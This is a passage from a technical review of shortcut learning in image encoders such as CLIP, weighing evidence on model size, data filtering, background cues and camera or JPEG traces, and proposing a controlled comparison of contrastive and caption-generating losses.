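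This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that larger CLIP models were more robust and that more data did not necessarily help. The disagreement is partly due to the benchmarks, since CounterAnimal uses natural photographs and varies one attribute, while UrbanCars uses pasted images and varies two. Both studies also tested LAION-2B models, where their results are closer. The drop on CounterAnimal shrank from 16.0 points with L/14 to 10.6 with bigG/14, and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 72.8% to 78.4% between the same two models.

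Low worst-group accuracy can also have a simpler cause than a shortcut. UrbanCars has two classes, and a model that tends to score "truck" above "sedan" for any car will misclassify some city cars whatever the background. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 prompt wordings, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. Their results by group still suggest shortcuts. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when both the scene and the second object matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. For training-set size, the two correlations were almost equal.

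### Does selecting the data help?

Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute the difference of about 25 points solely to selecting good training pairs.

But DFNDR-2B combines filtering with reinforcement, which supplies synthetic captions and the outputs of stronger models as extra training targets. DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, averaged 62.8%. Filtering might therefore account for about 9 of the 25 points, and the rest might come from better captions, the other training targets or differences between the networks.

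DataComp-1B and CommonPool-12.8B are a closer match, because the first is a filtered version of the second.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-12.8B, unfiltered | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp-1B, filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |

Models trained on the filtered set do about as well as those trained on the much larger pool it came from, but hardly better on UrbanCars. All three differences are smaller than the spread among models trained on DataComp-1B, and the two datasets were used with different sets of networks. The choice of data clearly matters, but "curated" covers several procedures, and only some of them seem to remove the correlations that UrbanCars tests.

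### When the background is good evidence

Some reliance on background is reasonable. Suppose that polar bears and brown bears are equally common in a collection, and that 90% of the polar bears but only 10% of the brown bears appear on snow. If appearance and background are independent for each species, the best prediction multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{polar}\mid \text{bear, snow})}{P(\text{brown}\mid \text{bear, snow})} = \frac{P(\text{bear}\mid \text{polar})}{P(\text{bear}\mid \text{brown})}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

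Snow correctly raises the probability that a blurred animal is a polar bear from 50% to 90%. In a sharp photograph, the animal's appearance alone might favour a polar bear by 99 to 1. On grass, the combined odds are still 11 to 1, so the model should get it right. A model that uses the background well will therefore lose some accuracy on unusual backgrounds, mostly on unclear photographs, but gain more on common backgrounds. A drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal is a fault only if it is larger than this expected loss, or if the user needs the model in places where the usual association between animal and background doesn't hold.

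Camera traces can also be useful. Stojnić and colleagues found that encoders trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at telling generated images from real ones.

Later training can remove some of an unwanted feature. Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer to a finished encoder and trained it against a classifier that predicted the JPEG setting. The table compares this method with stronger augmentation during training, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. The second row gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the wrong images rather than the right ones share the query's JPEG setting. The third row gives the change when the distractors share the query's camera type.

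| | Ordinary | Augmentation | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of JPEG setting | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Effect of JPEG setting on object predictions | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of camera type on retrieval | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Object accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The combination removed most of the effect of JPEG compression and about half of the effect of camera type, but lowered object accuracy by 1.7 points. The added layer also reduced sensitivity in released CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models. Later training can also introduce a shortcut, as fine-tuning CLIP on numbered image-caption pairs did.

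### Separating the loss from the data and the network

Released encoders differ in many ways at once. CLIP and DINOv2 have different training images, targets and augmentations, so the gap between them in camera sensitivity can't be attributed to the contrastive loss. Architecture may also affect camera sensitivity. Among encoders trained on ImageNet-21k labels, ConvNeXt-B grouped images by camera type more than ViT-H/14 did, but it also used a higher image resolution.

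Comparing hundreds of released models doesn't solve this problem if their designs vary together. It takes training runs in which one thing changes.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues, CLIP on 15 million pairs | Augmentation | Stronger augmentation reduces traces of image processing |
| Stojnić and colleagues, CLIP loss on three sets of photographs | Association between camera and topic | Stronger association increases reliance on camera type |
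| Sarridis and colleagues, 11 series of models | Network size | No consistent effect on UrbanCars |
| Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on planted features | CLIP loss or supervised training | The CLIP loss gives no extra robustness |

Only the last comparison bears directly on the loss. It is evidence against the idea that contrasting images with text protects an encoder from spurious features, but it doesn't show that the contrastive loss makes an encoder more vulnerable than supervised training does. CLIP's robustness on the older test sets can't come from the loss alone, because *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) classes CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, a much smaller dataset, as not robust.

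A direct test would train the same network twice on the same image-caption pairs with the same augmentations, once to pick the matching caption and once to write it. Repeating both runs with weak and strong correlations between subject and background would show how much each loss adds to the effect of the data. The two runs would still need similar overall accuracy, because an encoder that recognises objects less well can rely more on the background for that reason alone.
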